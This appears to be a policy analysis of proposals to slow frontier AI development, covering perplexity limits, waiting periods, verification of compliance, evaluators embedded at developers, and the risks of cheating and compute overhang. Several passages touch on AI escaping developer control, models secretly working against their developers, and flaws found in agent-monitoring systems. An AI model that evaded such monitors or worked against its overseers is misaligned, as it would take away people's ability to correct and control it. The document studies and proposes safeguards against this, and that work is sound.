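First, developers use different test data, and their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage with the same total error of 300, the one that divides it into 300 tokens has an error of 1.0 per token, while the one that divides it into 250 has an error of 1.2. Measuring the error per byte would remove this difference but would not settle which text to use. OpenAI's scores are measured on its own computer code, and a model can be good at predicting code but worse at predicting other text.

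Microsoft has already shown that its model can be compared with OpenAI's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data, and Microsoft's model uses the same tokens as OpenAI's. Suleyman called this a special case.

Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. Researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A regulator could not tell from a score of 0.70 whether the model could design a virus.

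The third problem, and the most serious for an agreement, is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, they could have built nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might slow development more now than it would have then, but developers could still respond by putting more effort into the later stages of training. For this reason, OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

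Finally, some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only about a sixth. Equal steps in the score could represent very different advances. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to produce larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum.

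There is also doubt about what the published scores show. Mowshowitz argues that perplexity and mathematics could both have improved because of general progress, without one causing the other. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly due to how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but still wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. Anthropic may have to wait until at least 14 December, because securities law restricts what it can announce so soon after its stock market debut. The company prefers tests of specific capabilities, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named one that could replace perplexity.

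### Waiting periods

A waiting period before a new model can work on its successor directly slows recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a "first small step". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports him saying that the company may lengthen it, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting that work immediately.

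Critics say the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. The waits in Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, compared with the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain.

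Häggström deliberately made generous assumptions. He assumed that six generations are left, though he thinks there may be fewer, and that development stops completely during each wait, though older models and human researchers would carry on. If older models do AI research at half the speed of the new one, they complete 30 days' worth of its work in a 60-day wait, so the wait delays the next model by 30 days. If they work at 80% of its speed, the delay is 12 days.

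| Wait per model | Most it can add over six generations | If older models work at half speed | If older models work at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

A wait delays a developer only if it would otherwise have used the new model during that time. If a developer would spend the first 30 days testing the model, waiting for a data centre to open or finishing a training run already under way, a 14-day wait would cause no delay and a 60-day wait would cause a delay of at most 30 days. Developers that know the rule in advance can schedule their work around it.

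Developers could also use a new model before its waiting period begins. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's February 2026 statement that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped its team improve the model's own training. A waiting period that starts when training ends would not prevent this. The exemption for safety research could create another gap, because one project might use a model to improve both a monitoring tool and a training method. If the rule applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a developer could avoid it by advancing in smaller steps.

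The strongest argument for waiting periods is that they would have more effect as development accelerated. According to Hyperdimensional, new models used to appear every six to nine months, then every three to four months once developers learned to train models to reason. Automated research could reduce the gap to one or two months. If each model were needed to build the next and would otherwise appear a month after it, a 90-day wait would lengthen the gap from one month to four. However fast the research became, a developer could complete no more than about four such generations a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

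A required wait between model generations would not limit how much each generation improved on the last. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, called the proposed waits "too fast" and told TechCrunch that Amodei's proposals would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could respond to such an acceleration if it acted before the next model was ready.

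Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He believes that a company in danger of destroying the world should take every chance to delay, whatever others do. Anthropic has avoided promising this. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

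### Delaying release

Release is the easiest thing for outsiders to check, since everyone can see when a product becomes available. Delaying it also gives software companies time to fix flaws before criminals can use the model to find them. A limit on release may be the most useful of the four limits against misuse by customers.

A ban on release does much less to prevent a developer from losing control of a model, because the developer can still run it internally. OpenAI's perplexity graph includes an internal model that is ahead of GPT-6.2, the newest version available to customers. A ban could even speed up research by freeing chips from serving customers, although the developer would lose revenue it needed to buy more. It could also leave the public knowing less about how far AI had advanced.

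In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they enter service. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can be used to design its successor before it is released. His November principles would cover training and internal use as well as release.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The length of the pause would therefore depend on Congress, which could end it early by passing weak regulations or leave it in force for years by failing to agree on any.

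A ban on AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities also needs a way to identify such AI. A calculator exceeds human ability in one narrow task, and recent models have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve, but neither can do everything a person can. A broad definition might cover useful scientific tools, while a narrow one might not apply until it was too late to enforce the ban. But a ban would discourage investment in superintelligence more than thresholds that developers can pass with sufficient safeguards, because companies could not expect to argue their way past a ban.

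### Pacing or a full pause

Amodei opposes a pause because of authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. His company has sometimes been more open to the idea. In June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the industry should consider slowing or pausing frontier development. Clark told CNN he wanted a "brake pedal" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself without human intervention*).

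Amodei's point about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if China carried on, the danger of rogue AI might come from Chinese models instead. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is large enough to make this danger manageable. More importantly, the objection does not apply to a pause that includes China. The blogger Scott Alexander has asked developers to say whether they would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer, because that would show whether he opposes pausing itself or only doubts that others would take part.

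If a slowdown delays the benefits of AI, people will die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. Nick Bostrom weighed this harm in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of people already alive. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

A simplified calculation shows why the delay would be brief. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If success would save everyone still alive, and the risk of disaster is 10%, a year's delay benefits people alive today only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.7 percentage points. A first year of safety work that halved the risk would easily meet that threshold, but a later year that reduced it from 1% to 0.8% would not. Counting future generations would justify a much longer delay, since they would lose everything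 in a disaster and very little from waiting.

Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely is the hardest of his reasons to assess. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident or how he would discover that he was wrong. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing down does not keep the car from going over an edge that nobody can see. Häggström first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the November essay.

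Amodei hopes that extra time would let developers run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, and better interpret and test their models. Operations can improve quickly. Anthropic says that moving staff to security helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it is hard to tell from the count how serious they were. There is no comparable measure of progress on alignment, so it is much harder to say how many months would be enough.

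The choice between pacing and pausing depends partly on whether safety researchers need stronger models to make progress. If they can still learn a great deal from current models, they could use a pause productively without creating new dangers. If the hardest problems appear only in more capable models, research during a pause would eventually yield less, and pacing would let researchers study those problems as they arose. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" as a reason to slow down, but this also suggests that researchers would have plenty to do during a pause.

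## Checking compliance and deterring cheating

### When keeping an agreement pays

In most of the race models described earlier, each developer chooses only once. The parties to a lasting agreement choose again every month, so one that cheats now may lose the benefits of the agreement later. Suppose a developer gets a payoff of c each month while everyone complies. If it defects secretly, it gets d each month for the L months it takes the others to find out. The agreement then collapses, and the developer gets p each month from then on. Undetected cheating is better for the developer than compliance, and a renewed race is worse, so d > c > p.

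The developer also cares less about later months than earlier ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next month. Complying forever is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c / (1 − δ). Defecting brings d for L months and p in every month after that, which is worth

[d(1 − δ^L) + p·δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Compliance therefore pays if c ≥ d(1 − δ^L) + p·δ^L, or

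δ^L ≥ (d − c) / (d − p).

With c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. Cheating then becomes worthwhile if detection takes longer than about 13 months at δ = 0.95, or about three months at δ = 0.8. A developer's δ is low if it is impatient, or if it expects a breakthrough or a new government to end the agreement soon anyway. Both are likely in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Inspectors cannot promise to catch a cheater by a given date. If they have the same probability q of catching one each month, complying is at least as good as cheating when q ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / [δ(c − p)]. With the same payoffs, q must be at least 5% at δ = 0.95 and 25% at δ = 0.8. Three independent checks that each have a 10% chance of success would together have a 27% chance, so several weak methods can replace a strong one.

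All these results assume that the other parties can still punish a developer after catching it cheating, which they may not be able to do if it has gained a decisive advantage by then. Suppose a cheating developer has a probability x of gaining such an advantage before detection, and that it then gets 10 a month forever with the advantage or 1 a month without it. Its average monthly payoff after detection is 10x + (1 − x), or 1 + 9x. If x is above 22%, this is more than the 3 it would get by complying, so the threat of ending the agreement wouldn't deter it, however patient it is. To prevent this, inspectors would have to find the project while others could still stop it.

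### Methods of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), researchers at the think tank RAND, explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors must check both that declared computing follows the rules and that nobody is hiding undeclared computing. Each of the main methods covers only part of this.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in 2025–26 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
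| Chip registry and sales records | Missing chips and unreported buyers | Under a year to set up | Nobody has tracked the millions of chips already sold |
| Data centre inspections | Missing, extra or altered chips | Under a year for counting, up to two for constant monitoring | Inspectors need access to sensitive sites |
| Satellites and electricity data | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now | Unreliable for small sites |
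| Network taps and power meters | Work that does not match a developer's records | Early pilots | Both sides must trust the equipment |
| Security features in chips | Which program and model a chip ran | Partly available, but insecure | Flaws are hard to fix after manufacture |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that a member of staff knows about | Usable now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
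| Embedded evaluators | Breaches inside a known company | Pilots since mid-2026 | The company sets the terms |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chips are easiest to count when they are new. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in their MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could register each chip there and track it to a data centre, and its owner would have to report any sale. At the data centre, inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample and install cameras to make sure no chips left. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could begin this within a year if they were willing to admit one another's inspectors.

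Older chips are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but knew which buildings housed only 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors and spies should find more. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

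Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by its cooling equipment. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times lower. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on today's largest training runs, but not the limits in that treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, the search for hidden chips will fail before other kinds of enforcement do. But if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of the agreement.

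The remote location checks described earlier could replace some visits. Scher and Thiergart expected them to take two to four years, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the checks as new but not invasive, and recommends using export controls to test such methods before an international agreement relies on them.

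### Checking what the chips do

A data centre that inspectors have counted and filmed could still be training a forbidden model. One way to check is to account for its computing time. The operator records every job, inspectors rerun a sample to check that the results match, and power meters show roughly how much work the chips did in total. Any unrecorded work must be too small to hide a violation.

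This requires very accurate records. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours of computing time. Suppose inspectors can account for 96% of it. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the remaining 4% is enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations a month. A cheat who used all of it would exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three months.

Inspectors also need to check the records without learning the developer's secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a method that uses a neutral data centre built and guarded by both sides:

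1. Equipment at the developer's data centre produces a short code for each piece of data it handles. The code does not reveal the data, but nobody can change the data later without the change showing.
2. The developer sends the actual data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. A program that both sides have examined confirms that the data match the codes and tests whether the work followed the rules.
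4. Only the result leaves the building.

The equipment in the first step could be the AI chips themselves. Some already offer confidential computing, which lets a chip run an approved program on secret data and sign the result. In a pilot with Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute used it to test a model confidentially. But Baker and colleagues doubt that it would withstand attacks by a determined government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technology. A serious flaw could require replacing millions of AI chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged that using these features to verify the work of AI chips still required more research.

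Alternatively, separate devices could record the traffic between chips. These can be simpler than AI chips and easier for both sides to inspect, and engineers could add some of them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for one, but the device would not detect undeclared chips.

The Oxford team thought engineers might need only several months of focused work to design, build and install such devices. It also thought states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Nobody has made that effort. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no AI verification technology was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. They propose a contest in which teams sign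 mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught, which would be a better test than any written estimate.

Some pilots have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a system that reruns jobs from a rack of Nvidia chips. It also says the company Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish the results, including failures. Amodo would gain from more spending on verification, and a single rack is much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

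The lack of mature verification technology is a bigger problem for pacing than for a pause. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without examining its software. To confirm that it is serving customers and not training a new model, they need tools that do not exist yet. Fist and his co-authors therefore warn that, without better verification, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

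### Whistleblowers

Staff can report violations that no device would detect, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers in authoritarian countries and their families.

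The method works best against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in any month. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that month is 33%, which is enough to deter even the impatient developer above. If 20 people know, the chance is 4%, which is too low to deter either developer. As AI models take over more research, a secret project will need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

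People also stay quiet because they fear losing their jobs. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect people who report legal violations or dangers to the public. An international agreement would need similar protection in every country that signed it.

### Embedded evaluators since September

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making promises about the pace of AI development verifiable. As he describes them in his September essay, they would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

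Developers had already tried more limited versions. In March, METR (2026) reported an exercise that found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring agents. Anthropic received the 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff could see even a redacted version. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. They worked under escort, on company devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed.

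In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and about as much access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it agrees with the removals. These terms are much closer to Amodei's promise than the earlier terms were.

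Six people can examine only a small part of a company that size. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). His objection is strongest if METR is supposed to vouch for everything Anthropic does. A small team might be enough to check one specific promise, such as the 14-day wait.

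Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

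OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
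| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says their access is "nothing like employee level". They cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise to match Anthropic.

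Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from that promise. They have a grievance against OpenAI, which said the firings involved improper sharing of information during work with outsiders. But the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators have published support their complaint. The firings may also make remaining employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

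None of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the most important gap for an agreement on pace. They may learn a lot about OpenAI's models and still be unable to tell a rival whether the company has slowed down. OpenAI could fix this by letting one of them see when each training run starts and ends and which models its researchers use. The main drawback for OpenAI would be the risk of a leak. CNA reports that developers already worry about evaluators' staff taking secrets to competitors.

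### Why research is harder to check than training

The methods Baker and colleagues describe apply to thousands of chips running for months, but research on better ways to build AI models can be much smaller in scale. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, each took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations, to develop. Eight H100s would take about four days to do that many operations at the speeds assumed above. A cluster that size would be below even the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's treaty, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

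But many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to find. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people could contribute to this research, which is few enough to interview or monitor, although many would object.

Even when inspectors can see the research, they have to judge its purpose. This is harder than checking the size of a training run against a limit, because a new training method might make a model safer, more capable or both. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking compliance, including resident auditors, advance registration of projects, and AI models that review code and report only suspected violations. Another mechanism, testing models for unexplained gains in ability, would reveal some secret research, but only after a developer had used it.

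Limits on recursive self-improvement raise similar problems. Even a waiting period, which has a fixed length, would be hard to check, because the developer could legally run the new model during the wait for customers or safety research, on the same chips it would use to cheat. Network taps or certificates from the chips might show which model had run, but inspectors would need to read the model's work to find out whether it had been helping to build its successor.

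Even measuring how much research AI already does is hard. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. In a May review, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

Automation could also make some checks easier. Monitoring AI models raises fewer objections than monitoring people, who have rights that limit how closely an employer or government may watch them. If most research took place in a few large data centres, inspectors could review a complete record of it. But a small model that can do research on consumer hardware would be very hard to find, so Scher's list also includes preventing such models from spreading.

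### Penalties and who could impose them

A penalty can make up for slow detection, provided the cheat is still weak enough to suffer it. If a defector also loses F when the others catch it, the condition for compliance becomes

δ^L ≥ (d − c) / [d − p + (1 − δ)F].

With the payoffs used above and δ = 0.8, a penalty of F = 20 means that detection can take up to six months, instead of three, and still deter cheating. That penalty equals ten months of the extra profit from cheating. For a large developer, California's $1 million fines would be far smaller.

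Within a country, a government could impose much larger fines, withdraw permission to train or release models, or prosecute the people responsible. Scher guesses that if the agreement he has in mind made frontier research a crime, total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he admits this is speculative. Companies have fewer options against one another because of competition law.

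No higher authority could punish the United States or China for cheating. Baker and colleagues list ways the other parties could respond, including resuming their own development, imposing sanctions or export controls, withholding shared benefits and, at the extreme, launching cyber or military attacks. Most of these also harm the country that uses them, so a threat to use them may not be credible. Washington also has less leverage because it already denies China the best chips. It could regain some by relaxing those controls as part of a deal and threatening to restore them if China cheated.

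The parties would first have to agree that a violation had occurred. Suppose inspectors have a 2% chance of raising a false alarm each month. Over two years, an honest country would have a 38% chance of facing at least one, so an agreement that ended at the first alarm would probably not last long. Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for an explanation, then moving on to a focused investigation, closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspect data centre and partial penalties. Because a company might cheat without its government's knowledge, Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, so that a government that stayed silent would look complicit.

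L in the formula includes the time all these steps take. If inspectors need two months to notice something, two to investigate and one to agree on a response, the cheater faces no consequences for five months. That delay would be acceptable at δ = 0.95 but too long at δ = 0.8 without an additional penalty.

Inspectors could enforce the rules much faster through the chips themselves. Manufacturers could design chips to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence, and inspectors could halt a violation by refusing to renew the licence. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's hospitals, banks and armed forces if these depended on the same chips. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown, but a country accused of cheating could block its own punishment if it were one of those parties.

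## How a slowdown can shift power suddenly

Inspections and penalties restrain only the developers that have joined an agreement, so a developer that stays out can take the lead during a slowdown. A member could also take the lead by cheating in secret. While a limit on training lasts, power concentrates among those who may still use the strongest models or who control access to them. When the limit ends, capability can jump suddenly as developers resume training on chips they had been barred from using for it.

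### A rival outside the agreement

If US developers paused, China would "race ahead", David Sacks told CBS News in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*. The earlier calculation of how long a lead lasts assumed a rival as fast as the leaders normally are. More generally, a rival that is g months behind and moves at speed v, where 1 is the leaders' normal speed, catches up with leaders who have slowed to speed r after

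g / (v − r) months.

If a developer with an 8-month lead slows to half its normal pace, a rival moving at the leader's normal pace catches up in 16 months. A rival moving at 70% of that pace takes 40 months, and one moving at less than half of it never catches up.

The formula assumes constant speeds, but with recursive self-improvement, a developer with better models could do research faster. Suppose each developer's possible speed doubles with every 12 months' worth of progress, measured at the leaders' present speed. A rival eight months behind then starts at 2^(−8/12), or 63%, of the leaders' normal speed.

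| Leaders' speed, as a share of what they could manage | Constant speeds (v = 1) | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Gap stays at 8 months | Gap grows to about 18.5 months' worth of progress in a year |
| 70% | Rival catches up after 27 months | Rival never catches up |
| 50% | Rival catches up after 16 months | Rival catches up after 20 months |
| 0% | Rival catches up after 8 months | Rival catches up after 10 months |

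Self-improvement therefore makes a mild slowdown safer for the leaders. If they stay above 63% of their possible speed, the rival never catches up. But self-improvement makes a deep slowdown more dangerous, because a rival that catches up then pulls away quickly. Three months after overtaking leaders running at half speed, the rival is more than five months' worth of progress ahead, compared with one and a half months' worth if speeds are constant. After about two years, speeds in this example become infinite, which chip shortages and slow experiments would prevent in reality. A leader that ran into those obstacles first could still lose its lead.

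In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks writes that Amodei and Altman say recursive self-improvement is already widening their lead. If they are right, they could slow down a little without much risk of losing that lead.

The supply of chips also affects the speed of AI development. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. As models take over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so its advantage in chips increasingly becomes an advantage in speed. Parrack also considers the risk that China might pool its chips while US developers kept theirs separate. If five US developers shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a pooled Chinese project.

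Export controls might also fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a projection that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington let China buy advanced chips. A decision about chip sales could change the race more than most safety rules would. The same article estimates that rules on testing and disclosure would add 1–2% to the cost of training. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, that would shorten US developers' lead by two to five days.

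Solving the hardest safety problems would take a much longer slowdown. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead. His *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China insisted on racing, US developers would resume at the slowest speed that kept them ahead. In the formula, they would have to raise r to at least v before the gap disappeared. This requires a reliable estimate of v, and a secret Chinese project could make the estimate wrong.

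The US government would also have to decide how small a lead it could tolerate. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and got no clear answer. Judging by US policy, the implicit answer was "the larger, the better", and a government that always wants a larger lead will never think its lead is large enough to allow a slowdown.

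However, losing first place on a benchmark would not necessarily shift much power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginally better model would produce military dominance, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is to accept models one or two years behind and try to win by using them more widely in factories, robots and weapons. A small lead matters most if self-improvement can make it much larger.

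### Why followers might slow down too

Chinese developers make some of their progress by drawing on US work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind. They can train on the answers of US models (distillation), adopt efficient techniques that US developers have already shown to work, buy the same specialised training materials more cheaply, read published research, or steal secrets. If US developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy.

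ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American ones in these ways. A follower can reach the frontier by copying but needs its own research to go further, so the gap g that matters for overtaking is closer to 13.5 months than to 6.5. If Chinese developers kept up their own research at full speed, they would need about 13.5 months to overtake US developers that had halted, and 27 months to overtake ones at half speed. If g were 6.5 months, they would need 6.5 and 13 months.

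The difference in computing power provides a rough check. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the US advantage at about 16 to 1, much higher than Parrack's 9 to 1. At the growth rate above, these ratios imply a lead of 16 to 24 months, but the measured lead is about six and a half months. American help could well explain the gap, though a larger share of chips devoted to training could also account for part of it. The estimate of 13 to 14 months is plausible, though nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done on their own. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both use this evidence to argue that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down.

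The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States. It singles out distillation because distillation probably matters a lot and is relatively easy to restrict. The Indian Express reports that Amodei also wants restrictions on distillation, along with chip controls and better protection against model theft. All of these measures would lower v, but they would also hold back anyone else who learns from frontier models, including small US companies.

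The effect on the US lead also depends on what developers limit. Because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power, a company that gives up half its chips suffers a one-time setback of five or six months of normal growth. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

Delaying the public release of finished models would weaken the US position less than slowing their development. If copying gains Chinese developers about six months and US companies delay release by six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. Chinese products might look more competitive at first, but the gap between the best models on each side would stay roughly the same or even widen. ChinaTalk does not call this pacing, because US developers could keep improving their models internally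 at full speed.

### A participant that cheats

Suppose several developers start level and agree to move at half speed, but one secretly continues at full speed. After eight months it is four months ahead, or about six with the self-improvement assumed above. A developer outside the agreement moving at full speed would gain just as much, but everyone would expect it, so the members could speed up, ask for government help or tighten their security. They can't respond to secret cheating in these ways until they discover it.

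A developer that secretly breaks the agreement cannot sell its best model without revealing it, and it has few advances to copy because everyone else has slowed down. It could still use the model for research or hacking, or to prepare products for when the agreement ends. The slower the others go, the more it gains from each undetected month, so a deep slowdown needs quicker detection than a mild one.

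Developers already have unreleased models with abilities that outsiders would not know about unless told. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that some of these models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan. Experts said the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. A developer that found a practical attack while breaking a slowdown agreement would have good reasons to keep it secret.

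Honest developers might also cheat because, as OpenAI complains, they cannot see what standards their rivals keep. If one member believes another is secretly ahead, it may start its own secret project to protect itself. Both could then break the agreement while publicly supporting it, and the public would not learn about either project until one developer had an advantage it was willing to use.

### Progress that builds up during a limit

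An overhang is computing power and research results that accumulate during a slowdown and that developers could use at once when it ends. Suppose a law stops the largest training runs from growing for a year, while the computing power available for a single run keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the rate Epoch estimates for training compute. When the limit ends, developers can immediately start a run four to five times as large as the last one. If researchers have meanwhile found methods that halve the computing power needed, the new run is equivalent to one eight to ten times as large as the last.

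With the limit, developers reach the final model in one jump instead of through several intermediate models, and only a little later than they otherwise would have. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that this would give safety researchers less time to work with each level of capability and society less time to get used to it. The group says it might be better not to pause if such catch-up growth were certain.

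The jump could be smaller, because part of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training. If available computing power only doubled during the year, the first unrestricted run would be twice as large. But developers also need chips to serve customers, so a training limit would not stop them from buying more.

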